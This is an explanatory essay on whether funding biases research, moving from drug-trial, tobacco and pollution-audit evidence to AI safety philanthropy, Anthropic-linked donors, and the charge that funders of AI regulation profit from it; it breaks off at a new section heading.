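Researchers in medicine, tobacco control and pollution have compared studies by who paid for them, and found that the results usually favour the funder. Whether this also happens in AI safety depends on how funding influences results, because a charity that owns AI shares is in a different position from a company that pays for a study of its own product.

### Drug trials, tobacco reviews and pollution audits

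The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would.

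Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were better at hiding who had received which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. The standard checklists for spotting bias therefore miss something, such as a company's choice to test its drug against a weak rival. Some of the gap could also have an innocent cause, since companies may be good at picking drugs that work before they pay for a trial.

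Sharing the cost of a trial may make its results a little less likely to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials funded jointly by industry and others.

The gap was far wider in research on passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. After Barnes and Bero allowed for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, only a tobacco tie predicted the conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). If 13% of authors without ties called passive smoking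 harmless, that ratio would mean about 93% of authors with ties did, and even the bottom of the interval would mean 71% did.

People who write reviews decide which studies to trust and how to sum them up, so they have more freedom than someone reporting a single trial. That may partly explain the larger effect. A report on an AI company's safety depends on the same sort of judgement. But Barnes and Bero could not tell whether the money had changed anyone's mind. The industry may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger.

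An experiment can separate those explanations. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes one in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to have a yearly audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audits often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors skipped the measurements.

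Working with the state regulator, the researchers put a random half of 473 plants under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees instead of the usual 24,000 or so. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more than inaccurate ones.

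Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones cut their pollution most. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

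The trial is the best evidence that paying reviewers differently changes what they report, though it covered only one industry regulator in one state. It also tested all the changes together. Central payment might have achieved much less without the repeat visits. Gujarat already threatened to disqualify dishonest auditors and barred auditors from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but neither rule had made them report honestly.

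### How money changes results

A sponsor can influence a study without researchers inventing data. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the Cochrane review, lists subtler methods, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions.

A funder can shape a whole field by choosing its questions. American tobacco companies set up a research council that boasted in 1986 of having spent more than $130 million on independent science. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that the people in charge of the money, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, but most of it had nothing to do with tobacco's effects on health.

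A funder can shift a field's findings just by choosing which researchers to support. Suppose 100 people study a product. Half use a method that finds harm 70% of the time, and half use one that finds harm 30% of the time. If each publishes one paper, half the papers find harm. If the manufacturer pays the second group enough to publish three papers each, the share falls to 40%, though nobody has changed their method or opinion. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) discuss this effect as "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

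They also give an example of how the choice of significance threshold can determine a finding. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted weaker evidence than usual (p < 0.1) when looking for benefits to users' well-being. Studies of the 2020 American election by Meta staff and outside academics used a stricter standard. One of them estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but treated the result as not significant because its adjusted value was 0.076, which would have met the standard used for benefits.

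Unwelcome results may also go unpublished. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that before Meta released its Llama 4 model, it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. If 27 models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will be about two standard deviations above the average. A company that publishes only that score misleads readers, even if it reports the score accurately.

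The hope of future income can influence findings even if the funder gives no instructions. Plants in Gujarat could choose their auditors, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business.

### What changes when the funder is a shareholder's charity

A drug company wants its drug to look good, and a failed trial can ruin the product. Coefficient Giving is the largest source of AI safety money, and its main donors have a connection to Anthropic's shares but much more money elsewhere. These donors also pay people to look for bad news about AI, whereas the tobacco council refused to fund anyone who took the danger of smoking as given. The financial motive is therefore much weaker than in the drug and tobacco cases, and on some questions it favors findings that contradict the donors' beliefs.

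Funders can influence the choice of questions and researchers almost as much from a distance, because this only requires them to have opinions. Campos and Schiff describe how a few early organisations with private donors, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied many of the concepts that AI safety researchers still use. Only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Critics have called the field a "near-monoculture". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also risked making its members think alike.

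This kind of selection could bias the field toward excessive alarm as easily as toward excessive favor for Anthropic. If a funder believes that extinction is a serious risk and supports researchers who agree, their papers will tend to agree too, whether or not the funder gains financially. This makes agreement within the field less reliable as evidence, since the funder may have selected for it.

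Some critics suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI products do now, as tobacco-funded research on pet birds drew attention away from smoking. A company might well prefer studies of a future superintelligence to studies of addictive chatbots. But the bird research did not examine cigarettes, while alignment research examines the companies' own models and sometimes finds faults in them.

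Charitable funding can still affect how findings are framed, but the effect is weaker because a charity does not normally run its grantees' experiments or write their conclusions. Grantees do, however, know what the charity believes. A charity also has less power to suppress a result than an AI company does, because it does not own the data. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, which exposes it to ideological as well as industry capture.

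The hope of future income may influence AI safety researchers more than medical researchers, because those who displease the main AI safety funder have few others to ask. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, as saying the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is not a neutral witness, since Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million. The article also reports that the income of Redwood Research, a laboratory that tests safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant all at once, so the drop may not mean that anyone withdrew support, but it does show how much a laboratory's income can depend on a few large gifts.

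Other private funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs and which has given $150 million since 2019, and Longview Philanthropy, which has put $198 million towards reducing AI risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that their money converges on the same organisations as Coefficient's. AI companies help to pay for some smaller schemes. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million for research, and its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute. The AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropists, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A researcher who wants to avoid both Coefficient and the companies therefore has a few other places to apply, but Tallinn, who backs one of the largest, is an investor in Anthropic.

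### What studies of AI have measured

Most research on AI funding counts financial ties, which is easier than testing whether they affect conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading universities. Large technology companies had directly funded 19 of the 33 (58%) who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced. Another 16 could not be classified. In their data, the proportion was also 58% (48 of 83) among everyone working on AI at those universities, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethics researchers.

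Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. The tobacco industry's motives came out only through litigation, and no similar collection of documents exists for technology companies. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to prove than deaths from smoking. Their comparison with the tobacco industry gives good reasons for suspicion, but they never tested whether company-funded researchers reached more favorable conclusions about the companies than other researchers did.

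The evidence is better on how funding affects the choice of research questions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only academics still worked on ethics and bias. Yet 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. If profit were the main reason for this neglect, the gap between companies and universities should be wider. Academics may avoid these subjects because the companies hold the data.

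Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough count for social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had recent ties to technology companies that the authors should have disclosed. Readers could have spotted such a tie in only 20% of the papers. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on users who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread it. This looks like the tobacco council's choice of questions, but the companies may have hired and funded people who already cared about the first subject.

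Papers with industry ties also got about twice as much attention as those without. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage in AI. Money could therefore influence what lawmakers read even if it didn't change any results. However, the papers may be popular because they use the companies' exclusive data.

Nobody has done an equally careful count for philanthropic money in AI safety. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several specialists doubted the neutrality of company research, and one thought the AI safety community was prejudiced against work from traditional academia, but these are opinions rather than measurements. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates an evaluator that earns fees from the companies it rates, but compares it with an ordinary evaluator using only two pairs of runs.

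Undisclosed ties also occur among people who do not fear extinction from AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that five of the 17 authors behind a prominent AI policy proposal did not disclose their positions at companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

### FrontierMath and SaferAI

One case that comes up often in arguments about AI money is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that developers use to show what their models can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, created it with funding that came partly from OpenAI, and disclosed this only after releasing the benchmark. Until then, readers could assume the test was independent of the companies whose models it ranked.

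The late disclosure was a serious lapse, but it does not show that OpenAI's money biased the test in favor of OpenAI's models. A better check would be to compare the models' lead on FrontierMath with their lead on equally hard tests that OpenAI did not fund. Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

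The same list shows that Epoch depends far more on Coefficient Giving. Epoch gives amounts for roughly $50 million in donations, and about $48 million of that is from Coefficient, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also invests in AI and semiconductor shares, partly as mission hedging, since any gains would come when its work matters most. These shares give an organisation that measures AI progress a stake in how investors see that progress.

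Defenders of the donors prefer to cite SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on its rating method. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Anthropic still ranks first among the 12 companies SaferAI rates.

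The downgrades rule out the charge that Tallinn's money buys steady praise, but a smaller bias is still possible. A neutral reviewer might have given Anthropic 1.4 or ranked another company first. Anthropic may also rank first because it deserves to. To tell which is true, someone would need to know what SaferAI would have written with a different funder.

A single report is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is biased. Suppose a neutral reviewer gives a company a good report half the time, and a biased one does so 1.27 times as often, the ratio in the Cochrane review of drug studies. Someone who starts with even odds that a reviewer is biased should raise the probability to 56% after a good report and lower it to 42% after a bad one. A study would need about 210 reports from each kind of reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.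 SaferAI and Epoch are only two organisations, and people remember them partly because their stories are striking.

### A study that could answer the question

The cheapest good test would use short records of AI models' behaviour instead of whole safety reports. Researchers could randomly label each record as coming from Claude or ChatGPT and ask reviewers to score its safety out of 100. They would show the same records to reviewers who depend on money from Anthropic's shareholders and to equally expert reviewers who do not. Each reviewer could score dozens of records, so the study would not need hundreds of organisations.

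The invented scores below show how it would separate the two biases that critics allege.

| Average safety score | Labelled Claude | Labelled ChatGPT | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who depend on Anthropic's shareholders | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Other reviewers | 58 | 56 | 57 |

Here the first group favours Claude by 10 points and the second by 2, so the extra leniency towards Anthropic would be 8 points. The first group is also 2 points harsher overall, which would be weak evidence that it exaggerates danger. Because the labels are random, the 8 points could not come from real differences between the two companies' models, but they could come from prior beliefs, since donors may choose to fund people who already trust Anthropic. Readers of a safety report would have reason to worry about the leniency whether it came from funding or from prior beliefs, but the remedy would be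 different.

To find out whether money changes people's views, a funder would have to award some grants by lottery. Coefficient, for example, could draw lots among applicants who narrowly qualify. A few years later, readers who did not know who had won could compare the winners' and losers' publications. FTX's collapse in 2022 created a rough version of this experiment, because many researchers lost promised grants for reasons unrelated to their findings. However, most of them soon had to seek money from the same small group of donors.

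Neither test would show how funding affects which questions researchers study, which is probably where a distant charity has the most influence. To test that, funders would need to publish the proposals they reject, with the applicants' permission. Outsiders could then see whether funders reject work that threatens AI companies' profits more often than equally good work that does not. This would also test Holly Elmore's charge that Coefficient protects Anthropic.

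## The charge that funders of AI regulation profit from the AI industry

Elmore thinks AI money keeps regulation too weak, but the opposite complaint is much better known. Critics say people with shares in Anthropic fund warnings about AI so that governments will pass laws that hurt its competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public.

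### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it to their benefit. A government can subsidize companies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes for their products or stop rivals from cutting prices. A few companies share the gains, so each has a good reason to lobby, while millions of customers share the cost and hardly any lose enough to fight back. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were usually stricter where trucks competed closely with railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

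Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers could profit from it without ever having to meet them.

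In the AI version, safety researchers are the Baptists and AI companies are the bootleggers. An effective altruist with Anthropic shares could be both, and might not know which motive was stronger. But a ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness even if it made bootleggers rich, so the fact that someone profits from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

Put together from its various versions, the charge has four steps:

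1. Donors with AI shares pay for fellowships, think tanks, journalism and political campaigns.
2. The people they fund spread alarm about AI and help to write rules.
3. The rules burden rivals, including the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
4. The donors' shares rise in value.

Critics have mostly collected evidence about who funds whom. Whether anyone profits depends on what the rules require and who has to obey them.

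### From Horizon to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that temporarily places people with technical knowledge in government offices. That December, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023) described the movement's billionaires pouring money into Washington. These early complaints were more about zeal than profit. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, few things unsettle Washington as much as an interest group that "truly believes they're the good guys".

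In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers. By November Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025).

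AI safety grants could plausibly total $1 billion over several years, but much of that money pays for laboratory work. Coefficient's technical safety team alone gave more than $140 million in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. Counting such grants as part of a campaign against AI greatly overstates the campaign's size.

The attacks grew after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic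 CEO*, then described an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that a memo circulated in the White House that week called effective altruism catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. The memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times. Days later, Amodei's critics aimed a second document at Trump before a White House dinner, Curi (2026) reports in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*.

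The passages of the memo that reporters quoted attack effective altruists' beliefs but don't identify anyone who profits from AI regulation. Forlini suggests the memo had a political purpose, because the administration feared that slower AI progress would help China and hurt the stock market. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, also complains that opponents of AI "doomerism" find it easier to attack the people than their arguments. The editorial calls the movement admirable but dangerous.

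### Which funding links hold up

Open Philanthropy published its grants to Horizon, but the influence of Horizon's fellows is harder to trace. A fellow in a senator's office can draft questions, summarise bills and suggest experts to consult, but the senator decides how to vote.

Evidence of influence is stronger at RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's work had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny also sat on Horizon's advisory board, and two of Horizon's leaders had worked at a think tank he founded.

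The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and helps pay for them to work in newsrooms. Its fellows have worked at the Guardian and Fast Company. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for The Blaze, points out that Moskovitz helps fund the center through his philanthropy, and that the center offers institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more. Crozier (2026) makes the charge more strongly in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, since "allies" implies that the funders act on the company's behalf.

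A New York Post investigation claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in newsrooms to spread its philosophy, according to a copy of the story in Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026). Placing a reporter in a newsroom does not by itself give the movement control over her stories, because her editor chooses and checks them. To support the claim, a critic would need to show that these reporters cover AI differently from colleagues on the same beat.

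Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. This is a clear case of a Tarbell publication printing a complaint against its own main funder, but one case proves little about the other stories or about which subjects reporters avoid.

The most detailed version of the charge comes from The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. It connects effective altruists to almost everyone who called for a slowdown in 2026, including METR, whose case needs separate treatment. Many of its facts about money are right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute do fund Encode AI, which helped organise the employees' open letter calling for slower development. But the article also has errors and weak links:

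- It describes Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded the institute, but other people run it.
- It connects Steven Adler, who helped organise the letter, to effective altruism through the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute promotes faster technological progress, so it is an odd place to recruit for a slowdown. Adler also worked on safety at OpenAI, a more obvious source of his views.
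- It counts accounts on a public effective altruist forum as evidence of membership. Anyone can open one, including critics.
- It states that two congressmen who proposed AI bills took donations from Anthropic. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so such lists normally add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee.

The same method could place The Stanford Review in Anthropic's network. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper, and his investment firm, Founders Fund, helped lead Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. These ties don't show that the newspaper works for Anthropic. In a small industry with a few rich investors, you can easily find a chain of acquaintances between almost any two organisations.

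The newspaper's point about publicity is stronger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that its leaders were "gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted that warning, so he had clearly planned the announcement. But he accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote Anthropic's shares.

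The table sorts the main links by how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy funded Horizon and RAND | Documented | Nothing |
| RAND's work informed federal AI policy | Documented by its chief executive's own claim | How much it changed the result |
| Horizon fellows steered rules to help Anthropic | Inferred | A rule, a change that a fellow made, and a gain to Anthropic |
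| Moskovitz's philanthropy helps to fund Tarbell | Documented | Nothing |
| Tarbell fellows write what its donors want | Inferred | A comparison with similar reporters |
| Anthropic funds Public First, a political group | Documented | Nothing |
| Tallinn runs the Future of Life Institute | Wrong | He is a co-founder |
| Donors planned the 2026 alarm as a single campaign | Inferred | Instructions or an agreement |

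In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt that AI companies use fear of extinction as marketing. He writes that current employees face pressure not to discuss the subject, especially at Anthropic, and that some of the most worried resign so they can speak. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies want as much alarm as possible, but weaker evidence against a plan in which the chief executive decides how much alarm the public hears.

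### Who has to obey the laws

A regulation can impose costs on a company and still leave it richer overall. Suppose Anthropic has 30% of a market worth $100 billion a year, and a new safety law shrinks that market by 10% because every developer has to release models more slowly. Anthropic would then need more than a third of the smaller market to earn more than it did before. The law could increase Anthropic's share by driving customers away from weaker rivals, but only if it applied to those rivals.

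Fixed costs also favor large companies. If a law costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of it on compliance. Anthropic's revenue in the year before its listing was roughly $37 billion, judging by its valuation, so it would spend less than 0.03%. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes this case against Amodei's plans, predicting that compliance costs would shut out smaller rivals. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation.

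That is a good reason to look at each law's exemptions. The table compares two California bills, New York's RAISE Act and the principles Amodei proposed for federal law in late November 2026.

| Rule | Who has to obey | Who escapes | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train; some large data centres; auditors | Developers of cheaper or smaller models | Asked for a weaker bill, then thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
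| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers below the computing threshold | Endorsed it |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | In the final version, large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Smaller developers | A co-founder criticised an early version; the company backed the final one |
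| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Smaller companies | Proposed them |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the sort of policy that Matheny said RAND had helped to inform. Even if donors bought influence over that order, the approach later bills took from it puts most of the burden on the biggest developers, which include Anthropic but not most start-ups.

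The thresholds also did not cover DeepSeek's V3, the best-known open-weight rival of the time, which the Chinese company released in December 2024. Its training used about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. Developers have since trained much larger models, so some open-weight companies may now have duties under these laws. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it doesn't ban the release of open-weight models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

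SB 1047 was a more serious threat to open-weight developers. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded, and the bill could have made developers responsible for some modified copies. Meta, then the leading American open-weight developer, opposed it. The bill is the best example of a rule that would have burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, yet Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to sue developers before any harm had happened, and to drop a proposed new regulator. People close to the donors wanted tougher rules than Anthropic did. The bill's sponsors included the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded.

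They disagreed over New York's bill too. Encode, which takes money from Tallinn's fund, supported it. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that an early version was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, state legislator Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Clark may have been worried about start-ups or about Anthropic, but either way he was arguing against a burden that critics say Anthropic wanted to impose.

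Anthropic's later support for SB 53 fits the capture theory better. The company already published the kind of safety plan that the law requires, so it had to do little to comply, while competitors that had done less faced more work. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published such plans, so Anthropic's advantage was small. A law with such light requirements seems unlikely to have much effect on a company worth $1.5 trillion.

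### Whether Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic

Amodei's principles would matter more, because they would let the government block models. They also have a better chance of becoming law than his earlier ideas did. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the principles were received coldly outside Anthropic.

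Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Regulators could stop a company from training or using a model if safety measures fell behind the model's abilities. Ordinary start-ups would be spared, but a company trying to enter the frontier would face all these requirements just as it became a serious competitor, which resembles the control of entry in Stigler's theory.

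The proposed waiting period could help or hurt the leading company, depending on the rule's exact wording. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. If Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival and both have to wait 75 days, Anthropic keeps its lead. But if the rule applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, the rival doesn't have to wait, and Anthropic's lead could shrink to as little as 15 days.

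Anthropic's 14-day trial covers only models that advance the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A law with the same scope would apply mostly to whichever company was ahead, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic.

Two other proposals don't look like attempts at capture. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey that law. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably ask for a single weak federal law and protection from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, would similarly let federal law override state law only narrowly, and only if the federal law were strong.

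But Amodei's preference for strict states could also help his company, because companies with large legal departments can bear the cost of complying with many separate laws more easily than smaller rivals can. In Reason, a critic of his earlier calls for transparency laws warns that 50 different state laws would be burdensome and might make models harder to understand. The size of the advantage depends on whether states keep exempting small developers, as California and New York did.

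Amodei's proposals on China offer Anthropic the clearest commercial benefit. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures would slow down Chinese companies, which make some of the best open-weight models and compete with Anthropic's paid ones. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) describes export controls as one of the few policies that seemed possible while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. Many American officials with no stake in Anthropic also want these controls, on security grounds. This is a real case of Baptists and bootleggers supporting the same rule, though Anthropic would benefit from the rule with or without the safety movement.

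Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) focuses instead on the outside testers, which it describes as a web of institutions that Anthropic and its associates directly control. Friendship and shared donors do not amount to control, but the testers do have an interest of their own, because if the law requires testing, somebody will be paid to do it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, the largest developers, about five companies, would have to hire licensed verification organisations. The Commerce Department would set standards for those organisations, including their independence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A safety group that campaigned for the law could later earn fees under it, even if its donors owned no AI shares.

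Karpf's objection to Amodei's role, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), does not depend on doubting his sincerity. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company winning the race should help decide how the industry is policed. This is a better objection than the claim that the alarm is a sales trick, because a founder can be honest about the danger and still suggest the rules he finds easiest to comply with.

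### Political money on both sides

Anthropic entered election politics directly in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Later reports put Anthropic's contributions at $40 million. Public First also supplies most of the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to The Stanford Review. One of Public First's founders, the former congressman Brad Carson, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which may help explain why that group's position is similar to Amodei's.

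The other side has raised more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. That is about three times what Anthropic reportedly gave Public First, though it compares one group's whole income with a single donor's gift to another. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.) Leading the Future's main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Bores, the sponsor of New York's bill, when he ran for Congress.

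Both sums are small compared with the fortunes at stake. Anthropic's $40 million is less than 0.003% of its value at the listing price. If a friendly Congress raised that value by even 0.01%, the gain would be more than three times what the company spent. The same is true for investors on the other side. Small amounts of political spending can be profitable, so the size of the spending doesn't show whether the motive is profit.

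This spending also differs from most effective altruist philanthropy. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns, and the law restricts their support for lobbying. Critics who treat Coefficient's grants and Anthropic's political gifts as a single network combine money with different owners and legal limits. AI profits reach elections most directly through a company's own payments, and this link exists for Anthropic's opponents as well as for Anthropic.

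### What the critics stand to gain

Sacks held public office, so his duty to the public was clearer than any private donor's. Ethics officials made his venture firm sell some but not all of its AI holdings. It still owns stakes in many AI start-ups and in SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI business. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that some administration officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. He left the post in March 2026 to co-chair a White House technology council and kept advising Trump.

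In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order that would have required the government to review AI models for longer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk later helped stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator. All of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China, Meta has released open-weight models, and Musk owns a competitor to Anthropic.

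Sacks had a conflict of interest under the definition that applies to donors, whatever his motives. His arguments could still be right, because if a $500 million threshold harms start-ups, it does so regardless of what his firm owns. But anyone who thinks Moskovitz's shares discredit the researchers he funds should apply the same standard to Sacks.

The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticises rich donors from the left. It argues that the movement's reasoning can give wealthy people moral permission to gather more money and power, because they can call their fortune a step towards a better future. This complaint is about who decides what the public needs, so it would apply even if every AI law were fair to small companies.

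### The charge that funders neglect a pause

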